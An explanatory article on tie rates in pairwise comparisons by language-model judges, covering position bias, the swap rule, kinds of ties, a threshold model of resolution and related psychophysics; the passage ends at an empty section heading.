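# Tie rates in pairwise evaluation by language models: what they show about a judge and how the prompt changes them

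## How a language model compares two answers

A language model judge is a language model prompted to evaluate other models' answers. It usually makes pairwise comparisons, in which it reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or, if the prompt allows it, declares a tie. Developers use these verdicts to rank chatbots, choose between versions of a model and filter candidate outputs. Judges differ widely in how often they declare ties, and it isn't obvious what this difference shows about them.

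### Why models do the judging

Using language models to compare answers became common with chat assistants, which older tests measured poorly. A conventional benchmark asks for a short answer that a program can check. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that such benchmarks could hardly distinguish a chat-tuned model from its base model, although users strongly preferred the tuned one. Their own questions include a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. That request has no single correct answer, and counting the words a post shares with a reference post is a poor way to judge its quality. A person can easily compare two such posts, but collecting thousands of human comparisons is slow and expensive.

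*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that language models are orders of magnitude cheaper than human annotators. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used five 2026 models as judges and paid between 31 cents and $7.28 per thousand judgments. Each judgment took roughly three to six seconds.

The judge could instead score each answer alone, say from 1 to 10, with the scores compared afterwards. That scales better, since ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. But Zheng and colleagues warned that separate scores may miss a subtle difference between two answers, and in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe direct comparison as more stable.

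### One comparison from start to finish

Zheng and colleagues give a complete example of a comparison. A multiple-choice question asks what happens if the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and a follow-up asks for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life. Answer A, from the base model LLaMA-13B, is three fragments that all repeat a phrase about increasing the money supply. Answer B, from the chat model Vicuna-13B, has one short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, GPT-4, receives instructions, the questions and the two answers, labeled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". It writes a few sentences of explanation and chooses B.

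B is clearly the better answer. But GPT-4 also called it accurate, even though its first example gets the economics backwards by suggesting that bond purchases may push mortgage rates up. A pairwise verdict ranks two answers but doesn't establish that the winner is good.

The instructions matter a great deal for ties. The default pairwise prompt from the same paper tells the model to act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and begin by comparing the answers and giving a short explanation. The prompt also warns against letting the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names influence the decision. It ends with the verdict format, in which the judge gives the letter of the better assistant, or C to declare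 a tie.

The prompt contains no other instructions on ties. It doesn't specify how close two answers must be to warrant a C, or what to do when both contain the same mistake, so the model has to decide.

Later prompts use much the same format. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, has the judge return "A", "B" or "tie" in a structured field, along with its reasoning. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives GPT-5 the same three options and asks for a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Lukassen and colleagues, however, define the verdict as the answer the judge prefers, which excludes ties.

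Two additions to the basic prompt are common. The first is a chain-of-thought prompt, which has the judge write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The default prompt used by Zheng and colleagues already asks for a short explanation, so their chain-of-thought prompt differs in having the judge first solve the question itself and then compare both answers with its solution. The second addition is a reference answer, a trusted answer given to the judge so that it can check the two candidates against it.

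### Position bias and judging in both orders

The default prompt tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, but judges don't always do so. In another case from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B gave rather similar lists of advice on business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first, and both times its reasons were that the answer was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics.

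Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the answer shown first, or the one shown second, whatever its quality. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of their questions twice and gave every pair of answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the answer shown first on 75% of pairs. The test was hard because two answers from the same model are often so alike that people can't tell which is better either.

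The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. If the two verdicts conflict, the evaluator records a tie. Zheng and colleagues call this the conservative approach. They also mention judging each pair once, with the answers in random order, and letting the bias average out over many pairs. Soumik still uses the conservative approach in 2026, though it requires twice as many judgments.

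How much the order of the answers affects the verdict depends on the judge. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the answers in 439 pairs and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o and at most 6 for the five models of 2026. They conclude that position bias "has almost disappeared" from such judges. Old and new models judged the same pairs, so easier material can't explain the drop.

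Other recent results show judges changing their verdicts when the two answers are swapped. The rate varies widely between models, so anyone using a judge has to check that particular judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, on a collection of machine-written summaries called SummEval, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs and picked the second summary both times on 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 conflicts and a much weaker preference for one position. Small models can be even less consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

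A judge's consistency also depends on the pair. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading, and sorted the pairs by how far apart the teachers' ratings were. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders 96% of the time on the quarter of pairs with ratings furthest apart, and 66% of the time on the closest quarter. So a verdict that reverses when the order is swapped is often a sign that the two answers are close, at least for that judge.

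Verdicts that reverse when the two answers are swapped also carry little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with known correct answers. Verdicts given in the original order matched the correct label 60–69% of the time when the swap left them unchanged, but only 47–51% of the time, about chance, when the swap reversed them. Recording a tie for reversed verdicts therefore loses very little information on average, though it does discard some correct verdicts.

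### How researchers test a judge

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels from another source, such as human annotators. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines the standard measure, agreement, as the share of samples on which the judge and the human annotators reach the same result.

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, with about 3,000 votes by expert labellers on answers from six models. On the first turn, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts agreed with the human votes 66% of the time when ties counted as a verdict, and 85% of the time when comparisons with a tie were excluded. Two humans agreed with each other 63% and 81% of the time on the same measures. The 66% is based on 1,343 votes and the 85% on 859, so there were roughly 457 disagreements in all, and GPT-4 and the human picked opposite winners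 in only about 129 of them. In the other seven out of ten disagreements, one picked a winner and the other called a tie.

Human labels are noisy too. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that human judgments were unanimous on 1,132 of 1,814 answer pairs in MT-Bench.

The second way to get labels is to construct pairs in which one answer is known to be better, for example by planting a bug in a copy of a working program. *RewardBench*, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), combines pairs of this kind with human-checked preferences. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, safety and reasoning, and each comes with one chosen and one rejected answer. The benchmark was designed for reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, but researchers now use it to test judges too.

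No pair in RewardBench is labelled "equal", so a tie verdict can never match the label. On MT-Bench it sometimes does, because the human voters could also call ties. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) fills part of that gap with 102 prompts that have several equally valid answers. One asks for a colour of the rainbow, so a strong preference for "red" over "green" would be a mistake.

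### Counting ties

The tie rate is the share of comparisons that end in a tie. Suppose a judge compares chatbot X with chatbot Y on ten questions, seeing each pair of answers in both orders, and the evaluator counts a question as a tie when the two verdicts conflict.

| Questions | Verdict with X shown first | Verdict with Y shown first | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 | X | X | X wins |
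| 3, 8 | Y | Y | X loses |
| 5 | tie | tie | tie |
| 6, 10 | X | Y | tie |

X has five wins, two losses and three ties, so the tie rate is 3/10, or 30%. X won 50% of all comparisons, or 5/7 (71%) of those with a winner. On question 5 the judge chose the tie option, while on questions 6 and 10 it picked whichever answer came first, and the rule counted the conflicting verdicts as a tie. Neither the tally nor the tie rate shows which chatbot actually gave the better answers.

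Tie rates vary widely in practice. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), several models compared search passages whose relevance was already known, and their tie rates ran from about 24% to over 45%. Changing only the prompt can change the rate by about as much. Under the swap rule, Soumik recorded ties for Claude Sonnet 4 on 32.8% of MT-Bench pairs with a minimal prompt and on 12.5% with a more demanding one. Human judges also declare ties. For Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, and 21.1% where the two models were closely matched.

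Some of these ties are errors and some are correct. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as the desired verdict when two answers have the same substance. When one answer is moderately better, it treats a tie as a loss of resolution, which is the ability to pick the better answer when the difference is small. A tie rate combines both kinds, so if one judge ties on 40% of pairs and another on 10%, we can't tell from those rates alone which judge is better.

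## Three ways a comparison can end in a tie

A comparison can end in a tie because the judge calls one, because it picks different winners when the answers swap places, or because it gives both answers the same score. The same judge can tie on a pair under one procedure and pick a winner under another.

A declared tie occurs when the judge chooses a tie option in the prompt. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) word this option as "no preference". They include it because two answers may be equally correct or equally wrong, and forcing a choice would then add noise.

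A contradiction tie occurs when the judge picks a different winner in each order. Under the swap rule, the evaluator records this as a tie, even though the judge never rated the answers equal.

An equal-score tie occurs when the judge gives both answers the same score. The judge scores each answer separately and is never shown the two together.

### One pair under three procedures

Guan and Du give a pair of answers that shows the difference. The problem, from a competition, is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. Both solutions correctly show that 7 must sit between 1 and 2, which can happen in two ways, and that each way leaves four arrangements of the other numbers. One solution stops there, with an answer of 8. The other multiplies by the seven places where the 7 can go and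 gets the correct answer, 56. One answer is known to be better, so this is a known-gap pair and any tie is an error.

Suppose a judge handles this pair under three procedures, with the following invented verdicts.

| Procedure | What the judge returns | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Score each solution alone | 85 for both solutions | Equal-score tie |
| Pick a winner in both orders | Whichever solution comes first | Contradiction tie |
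| Pick a winner or declare a tie, in one order only, with the correct solution first | The correct solution | Correct win |

With the same judge and solutions, two of the procedures produce a tie and the third produces a correct win. That win doesn't prove the judge is skilled, because this judge would have picked whichever solution came first.

In Guan and Du's example, five judges each compared the solutions on a single criterion. Four preferred the correct solution. The fifth checked only the units and had no preference, which was reasonable because the solutions differ in their counting. Guan and Du argue that a judge could easily miss the counting error when reading the wrong solution alone, but that the error stands out when the two solutions are side by side.

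### Equal scores and coarse scales

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tests this idea on 7,000 pairs of answers from Llama models to questions from Chatbot Arena. Each answer had a stored reference score that served as the ground truth. GPT-5 judged the pairs in two ways. In one, it gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 100, without explanation. In the other, it saw both answers and chose A, B or a tie.

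Separate scoring produced ties on 59.8% of the pairs, and direct comparison on 3.9%. Direct comparison was also somewhat more accurate when it picked a winner, agreeing with the reference scores 81.1% of the time, compared with 75.2% for separate scoring. If a tie counts as half right, accuracy was 60.5% for separate scoring and 80.6% for direct comparison. Recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a method achieves, was 21.1% for separate scoring and 61.2% for direct comparison. The overall results are better than they would be on ordinary pairs, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

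GPT-5 gave equal scores to the two answers in nearly 4,200 pairs, and on 3,662 of these the reference scores favoured one answer. Direct comparison picked a winner on 97.9% of those 3,662 pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the reference scores were close to 94.1% where they were far apart. So GPT-5 could tell apart many of the answers it had scored equally, but direct comparison also turned more than 700 ties into errors by picking the worse answer.

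Part of the drop in ties comes from the comparison prompt, which allowed ties only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable". A more permissive prompt might have produced more ties. But pressure to choose can't explain GPT-5's accuracy on the pairs with equal scores, because guessing would have been right only about half the time.

The scores hid these differences because GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores. Wang and colleagues observed a similar pattern in GPT-4o, which strongly favoured multiples of 5 on a 99-point scale. On average, it gave each multiple of 5 a probability of 3.6% and each number next to one 0.2%. A judge that works this way might give 85 to two answers that deserve 84 and 87. If it is asked which answer is better, it doesn't have to turn the difference into a number, so rounding doesn't hide it.

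The number of available scores only partly explains the ties. If GPT-5 had spread its scores evenly and independently over 20 values, one pair in 20 would have tied. The actual rate was far higher because answers to the same question tend to get similar scores. In the study's main data, which left out the deliberately bad answers, 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between questions and 26% was between answers to the same question. Most of the variation in scores therefore didn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

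Adding more points to the scale doesn't reliably reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one on RewardBench, without asking the judges for reasoning, equal-score ties fell from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o.

Some of the information lost in a tie can be recovered from the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible score before it writes one. The usual method keeps only the most likely score, so two answers can both get a 7 even if the model gives one of them a much better chance of an 8. Wang and colleagues averaged all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and used the averages to choose between answers that had tied on the 9-point scale. With ties in the averages counted as half right, accuracy on these pairs was 72% for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge still read each answer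 alone, so the gain came from using the discarded probabilities rather than from seeing the answers side by side.

Breaking more ties does not necessarily help a judge find the better answer. When the best-of-N study averaged five of the judge's scores for each answer, the share of four-answer sets with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%, but the share of correct selections rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Direct comparison can even do worse than separate scoring. In a smaller test, the judge chose the best of four answers either by scoring each one or by comparing every pair. With GPT-4.1-mini, recovery was 26.2% for scoring and 12.3% for comparison, and with GPT-5 it was 79.8% and 68.6%. The GPT-5 test covered only 40 questions, so its exact figures are uncertain.

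As another check on coarse scoring, the study sorted the scores into 20 bins, and the tie rate rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The paper takes this as a sign that coarse scores do not fully explain the ties. But GPT-5 was already using only about 20 values, so the binning removed little detail, and the check is weak support for that conclusion.

### What split votes consist of

Contradiction ties come instead from conflicting verdicts. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) collected four verdicts on each pair, using two wordings of the prompt, each with the answers in both orders. The result was a tie if each answer got two verdicts.

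Votes can split evenly in several ways. The judge might choose the answer shown first all four times, or the answer shown second all four times. It might also consistently choose one answer under one wording and the other answer under the second wording, in which case the split is due to the wording rather than the order. Feng and colleagues counted these patterns for two judges, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, in 3,200 votes per column of the table below. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, with almost no randomness at 0.

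| Pattern behind the even split | Qwen, temperature 0 | Qwen, temperature 1 | Gemma, temperature 0 | Gemma, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first answer shown | 905 | 357 | 233 | 221 |
| Always the second answer shown | 4 | 29 | 12 | 11 |
| One answer under one wording, the other under the other | 1 | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| First position under one wording, second under the other | 19 | 115 | 3 | 4 |
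| All even splits | 929 | 601 | 250 | 240 |

At temperature 0, 97% of Qwen's even splits came from always choosing the first answer. Random variation can't explain this, because Qwen gave different verdicts on fewer than 1% of exact repeats. At temperature 1, position accounted for only about two-thirds of the splits. Gemma had far fewer even splits than Qwen, but nearly all of them came from position at both temperatures.

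The answer shown first was always labelled A, so the judges may have favoured the letter rather than the position. Either way, the content of the answers did not cause the splits.

The judge can still take quality into account, because position mostly decides the verdict when the judge sees little difference between the answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised Qwen's rate of even splits by 36.8 percentage points on pairs where it had at most a weak preference, but by only 0.7 points where it clearly favoured the correct answer. This fits Brocai and Becker's finding that verdicts reverse more often on close pairs.

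The rate of contradiction ties depends on the judge's position bias as well as on how close the answers seem. Feng and colleagues describe a simple model of a judge that picks the better answer 60% of the time on average. If it does so at the same rate in both orders, about 35% of its four-verdict votes are evenly split. If position bias makes it pick the better answer every time in one order and 20% of the time in the other, the average is still 60%, but 64% of the votes are evenly split.

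Feng and colleagues also tried to shift the bias directly by adding a false hint to Qwen's prompt, saying that the better candidate was usually B, the one shown second. The hint contained no information about either answer, but it changed the mix of Qwen's splits. On 120 new pairs, splits from always choosing the first answer fell from 11.0% of votes to 4.2%, while splits from always choosing the second rose from 1.0% to 3.1%. The total changed less, from 17.7% to 15.1%, which could be chance. Gemma received the opposite hint, and its splits didn't clearly change.

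### Combining the two orders before or after the verdict

The swap rule uses only the final verdicts. A judge that strongly prefers one answer in the first order and slightly prefers the other after the swap gets the same result as a judge with no overall preference.

For the counting question, suppose the judge gives the correct solution a 95% probability of being better when it comes first, but only 40% when it comes second. If the evaluator extracts a verdict from each order and then combines them, the correct solution wins once and loses once, so the result is a tie. If the evaluator averages the probabilities first, the correct solution wins with 67.5%, because averaging largely cancels the position bias and the judge preferred the correct solution more strongly in one order than it preferred the other solution in the reverse order.

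Wang and colleagues compared these two methods on pairs with a known better answer. The judge wrote a short explanation, then chose one of the two answers or declared a tie. A recorded tie earned half a point. For Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, accuracy was 56.7% when they combined the orders after extracting the verdicts and 73.1% when they combined them before. On MT-Bench, the corresponding figures were 57.5% and 78.1%. Both methods give the same result when the two verdicts agree, so the gains come from pairs on which the verdicts differed. Since a tie earned half a point, averaging the probabilities must have given the better answer much more often than not on those pairs.

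*Will the Judge Flip?* found that a verdict that reverses after the swap is right only about half the time. It used different judges and questions, but the two findings are also compatible. Even if a single reversed verdict is no better than chance, the strengths of the two preferences, which the swap rule discards, may together still favour the better answer.

The choice of method barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy, which went from 88.1% to 88.4% on RewardBench and from 86.1% to 86.5% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o was already a much more accurate judge, and ties from conflicting verdicts were lowering its accuracy only slightly.

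A drawback of combining first is that it replaces ties with definite winners, which makes each mistake more serious. For Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, the mean squared error, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than ties, rose from 0.240 to 0.265. An evaluator who only needs to pick the better answer may accept this, but one who wants to know how sure the judge is should keep the averaged probability. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which the text of a verdict doesn't contain.

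### Which ties point to the judge

Declared ties are the most direct evidence about a judge, because only they record a verdict that neither answer is better. But how often a judge declares them still depends on the prompt. GPT-5 was told to avoid ties, so its 3.9% rate is weak evidence of how often it would declare one without that instruction.

Contradiction ties also come from the judge, but they reflect a mixture of weak preference and position bias. Qwen leans towards the first answer, but in Guan and Du's tests GPT-5-mini chose the first of two solutions written by GPT-5.2 only 32–36% of the time. Whether such a bias affects the tie rate depends on the procedure. Guan and Du also run each comparison in both orders, but they choose a winner at random when the picks conflict, so conflicts that would count as ties under the swap rule do not count as ties in their results.

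The drop in one judge's tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% suggests that equal-score ties mostly reflect the procedure, but judges also differ in how finely they use a scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5.2 gave equal scores on 24.8% of pairs from a shared sample of 500 questions, while four other judges did so on 55–61%. Judges with similar tie rates can still differ in ability. Claude Sonnet 4 tied on 59.7% of pairs and Llama-3.3-70B on 60.7%, but when they scored the two answers differently, Claude favoured the better one 77.7% of the time and Llama 60.4%.

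Some recorded ties don't clearly belong to any of these kinds. A judge may pick an answer in one order and declare a tie in the other. Zheng and colleagues count this as a tie, because their swap rule requires an answer to win in both orders. When Wang and colleagues combine extracted verdicts, they count the answer with one win and one tie as the winner.

A tie count can also include outputs with no valid verdict. Wang and colleagues' program records a tie when it can't find a valid verdict in the judge's output. Feng and colleagues count invalid outputs separately, and in one of their tests these made up 81.74% of Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs. Counting them as ties would have made Haiku seem almost unable to choose, when in fact most of its outputs contained no usable verdict.

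A tie rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which kinds of tie it includes. GPT-5's direct comparisons show that it could tell most of the answers apart, though its 59.8% tie rate alone might suggest otherwise. Soumik's 32.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 may combine real verdicts of equality with position bias, because the judge could declare a tie and the swap rule could add more. An evaluator can count the two separately later only if the verdicts from both orders are saved.

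## What resolution is and how the tie rate depends on it

Resolution is a judge's ability to pick the better of two answers when they are close in quality. Most judges prefer a complete and correct answer to gibberish, so the differences between judges show up mainly on close pairs. Similarly, almost any kitchen scale can distinguish one kilogram of flour from two, but only a good one can distinguish 500 grams from 503.

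Whether a judge declares a tie depends on how precisely it estimates the difference in quality between two answers and on its tie threshold, the smallest estimated difference at which it picks a winner. New instructions may change the threshold without changing how well the judge tells answers apart.

### Accuracy, consistency and confidence

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels, so it depends on the pairs as well as the judge. A judge that is right on 95% of easy pairs may have lower resolution than one that is right on 70% of hard pairs. Accuracy can be used to compare the resolution of judges only if they judged the same pairs under the same rules for ties.

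Consistency is how often a judge repeats its verdict when given the same pair again, with the answers in the same order or swapped. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, but it has no resolution if length is unrelated to quality on those pairs.

Confidence is the judge's own rating of how sure it is. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) considered asking the judge for a confidence score and weighting its verdicts by that score, but found that the model almost always gave a high one. Scores that hardly vary can't separate close pairs from clear ones.

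### A threshold model of declared ties

A simple model shows how noise and the threshold combine. Suppose one answer is better than the other by an amount d. The judge perceives d plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. It picks the better answer if the perceived difference is above the threshold t, picks the worse answer if it is below −t, and declares a tie otherwise.

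The units of quality are arbitrary, so only ratios matter. The ratio d/s measures resolution on pairs with gap d, because a given gap is easier to detect when the noise s is smaller.

Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The perceived difference has mean d, so it falls below t with probability Φ((t − d)/s) and below −t with probability Φ((−t − d)/s). Subtracting gives the chance of landing between the two:

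P(tie) = Φ((t − d)/s) − Φ((−t − d)/s)

The wrong-win rate, the share of all pairs on which the judge picks the worse answer, is Φ((−t − d)/s). The correct-win rate is Φ((d − t)/s).

The next table applies these formulas to pairs with a gap of 1. The numbers are illustrations, not measurements of real judges. Decisive accuracy is the share of correct picks among the comparisons that did not end in a tie.

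| Noise s | Threshold t | Correct wins | Ties | Wrong wins | Decisive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 24% | 7% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 60% | 17% | 23% | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 48% | 2% | 96% |

With the threshold at 0.5, the noisiest judge ties on 17% of pairs and the least noisy on 16%, but the noisiest picks the worse answer on almost a quarter of pairs and the least noisy almost never does. A little noise sometimes moves the perceived difference down into the tie band, while a lot of noise often moves it past the band, so that the judge picks the worse answer instead of declaring a tie. For this gap and threshold, the tie rate peaks at about 24% when s is 0.95 and is lower when s is smaller or larger.

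The last row has the same noise as the second, so the judge's resolution is the same, but doubling the threshold doubles the tie rate from 24% to 48%. About four in five of the added ties replace correct verdicts. Decisive accuracy still rises because wrong wins fall by a larger proportion, two-thirds.

When the answers are truly equal, however, the most precise judge ties most often, and those ties are correct. With d = 0 and t = 0.5, the three noise levels give tie rates of 68%, 38% and 20%. If half the pairs in a test set are equal and half have a gap of 1, the overall tie rates are 42%, 31% and 19%, so the most precise judge still has the highest tie rate.

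These examples fix the threshold on the scale of quality. A judge's threshold might instead depend on its noise, so that it names a winner only when its confidence is fairly high. If t is always half of s, the tie rate on pairs with a gap of 1 does rise as resolution falls, from 6% to 24% to 34%. So the tie rate can rank judges by resolution if they judge the same pairs and their thresholds are the same multiple of their noise.

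Language models may not do this. A judge that is almost always highly confident doesn't seem to estimate its own noise well. The threshold also seems to depend on the prompt's wording, since Dadkhahi and colleagues found that three versions gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tie rates from 12% to 38% on the same translations. The wording might also have changed the noise, and tie rates alone can't distinguish the two effects.

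### Estimating resolution and the threshold separately

Known-gap pairs make it possible to separate the two, because they reveal which picks are wrong. Let c be the correct-win rate, w the wrong-win rate and z the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The model gives z(c) = (d − t)/s and z(w) = (−d − t)/s. Subtracting one from the other removes t, and adding them removes d:

d/s = (z(c) − z(w))/2

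t/s = −(z(c) + z(w))/2

Consider two invented judges that each tie on 30% of the same pairs.

| Judge | Correct wins | Ties | Wrong wins | Resolution d/s | Threshold t/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 66% | 30% | 4% | 1.08 | 0.67 |
| Q | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.27 | 0.40 |

For judge P, z(0.66) is 0.41 and z(0.04) is −1.75. Half the difference is 1.08, and half the sum with its sign reversed is 0.67. P's resolution is about four times Q's, although their tie rates are equal. Both judged the same pairs, so the gap d is the same for both, and P's noise must therefore be about a quarter of Q's.

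The calculation assumes that all pairs have the same gap, and few test sets come close. Suppose a judge has s = 1 and t = 0.5, and that half the pairs have a gap of 0.2 and the other half a gap of 3. The judge will get 69% right and 12% wrong. From those rates, the formulas give a resolution of 0.83 and a threshold of 0.34, but the average gap is 1.6 and the threshold is 0.5. Sorting pairs by the size of the gap and doing the calculation separately for each group reduces the problem.

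It also assumes that the judge has no position bias. If a bias adds b to the perceived difference when the better answer comes first and subtracts b when it comes second, the evaluator can apply the formulas to each order separately, which gives (d + b)/s and (d − b)/s, and average the two results to get d/s.

The assumption of normal noise is the hardest to check. A judge that misunderstands a kind of question may pick the wrong answer every time, and such errors don't behave like random noise around the true gap. The estimate of resolution is also sensitive to rare errors. If a judge picks the better answer on 66% of 200 pairs, the formula gives a resolution of 1.49 if it picks the worse answer once, 1.29 if it does so three times, and infinity if it never does. An evaluator therefore needs many pairs, or pairs hard enough to produce a fair number of mistakes.

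### Contradiction ties follow a different formula

A judge that must pick a winner in each order has no tie threshold, so it ties only when its two picks contradict each other. Suppose it picks the better answer with probability p in either order, and the two runs are independent. It contradicts itself when it is right in one order and wrong in the other. This can happen in two ways, each with probability p(1 − p), so the contradiction rate is 2p(1 − p).

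The contradiction rate is 18% when p is 0.9, 42% when p is 0.7 and 50% when the judge is guessing. In the threshold model, setting t to zero makes p equal to Φ(d/s). For a gap of 1, the judges with noise of 0.5, 1 and 2 would then have contradiction rates of 4%, 27% and 43%. Without position bias, contradiction ties rank these judges correctly, unlike their declared ties.

Position bias can change the contradiction rate even when the noise and the gap stay the same. Suppose the judge with noise of 1 also has a bias of 2 towards whichever answer comes first. It then picks the better answer 99.9% of the time when that answer comes first and 16% of the time when it comes second, so its contradiction rate rises from 27% to 84%.

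Changing the verdict on more than 50% of pairs when the order is swapped is evidence of position bias. Without that bias, independent runs would disagree on at most half of pairs on average, however the pairs vary. If the judge can also declare a tie in either order, the limit rises to two-thirds because the two verdicts can differ in more ways. Claude-v1 exceeded that limit in the test by Zheng and colleagues, changing its verdict on 76% of pairs.

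A low contradiction rate is harder to interpret. If half the pairs are obvious to the judge and it guesses on the rest, it is right 75% of the time and the formula predicts 37.5% contradictions, but the true rate is 25%. More importantly, the formula counts only errors that vary between runs. A judge that confidently makes the same mistake in both orders is wrong but does not contradict itself. At low temperature, when repeated runs are nearly identical, most of a judge's errors may be repeated in this way.

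An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can separate preference from position bias directly. *BayesJudge* proves this using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability of winning to the other's. If the bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds in one order of the answers and subtracts the same amount in the other, half the sum of the two log-odds is the preference and half the difference is the bias.

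In the earlier counting question, the judge's probabilities of 95% and 40% for the correct solution become log-odds of 2.94 and −0.41, so the preference is 1.27 and the bias 1.67. The bias is larger than the preference, so the verdict reverses when the solutions are swapped. Without the bias, the judge would give the correct solution a probability of about 78%. We can't calculate this from a single order, which gives only the sum of preference and bias.

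### "Equal" verdicts in psychophysics

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out the idea of a noisy perceived difference in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, for experiments in which one observer compares many stimuli two at a time. His law applied when the observer was not allowed to answer "equal". Researchers who used it were in effect assuming that people can perceive any difference, however small.

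The 1959 Virginia Polytechnic Institute thesis *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* drops that assumption. It notes that judges often have no real preference, and that the methods of the time forbade ties, ignored them or divided them between the two items. It proposes that a judge declares a tie whenever the difference in its responses lies between −t and t, and it estimates t from the data. This is the threshold model above, with the noise fixed at 1 as the unit of measurement.

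*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) uses a similar model with a separate boundary on each side of the tie band. These boundaries are part of the observer's decision process. If they are at different distances from zero, the observer leans towards the first or the second stimulus even when perception is unbiased.

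The width of the band can therefore reflect the observer's attitude. A cautious person may answer "equal" more often than a bold one with the same eyesight. García Pérez and Alcalá Quintana, in *Shifts of the psychometric function*, discuss experiments by Morgan and colleagues in which unsure observers could deliberately shift the measured curve by changing their response strategy. Those observers had only two possible answers, so the experiments don't measure "equal" verdicts directly, but they show that a response made under uncertainty is partly a choice.

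García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana argue that without a tie option, uncertain observers have to guess, and any preference for guessing "first" or "second" gets mixed up with what they perceive. Their simulations recovered the model's parameters more accurately from three-way answers, which allow ties, than from forced choices. Fechner and other early psychophysicists used three-way answers widely, but the format fell out of favour when signal detection theory arrived.

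*BayesJudge* proves a related limit for the labels that people or models give. If 60% of forced choices favour A, that result could come from a judge that would give no ties when unforced, or from one that would favour A in 30% of unforced verdicts, favour B in 20% and call the other half ties.

In a comparable experiment on language models, Dadkhahi and colleagues took 336 pairs of translations that human raters had judged equal and showed each pair in both orders. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose, it picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. When it could declare a tie, it did so 253 times, and its remaining picks were much more balanced, at 220 and 199. The indecision model would predict this if the judge had been guessing "first" when it saw no difference.

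Qwen3-Next-80B fits that explanation less well. When forced to choose, it favoured the second translation by 363 to 309. With a tie option, the counts were almost even, at 318 and 322, but it declared only 32 ties and picked the first translation more often than before. Ties alone can't explain the whole change, so the new prompt must also have changed which translation it chose.

### Two statistical models of ties

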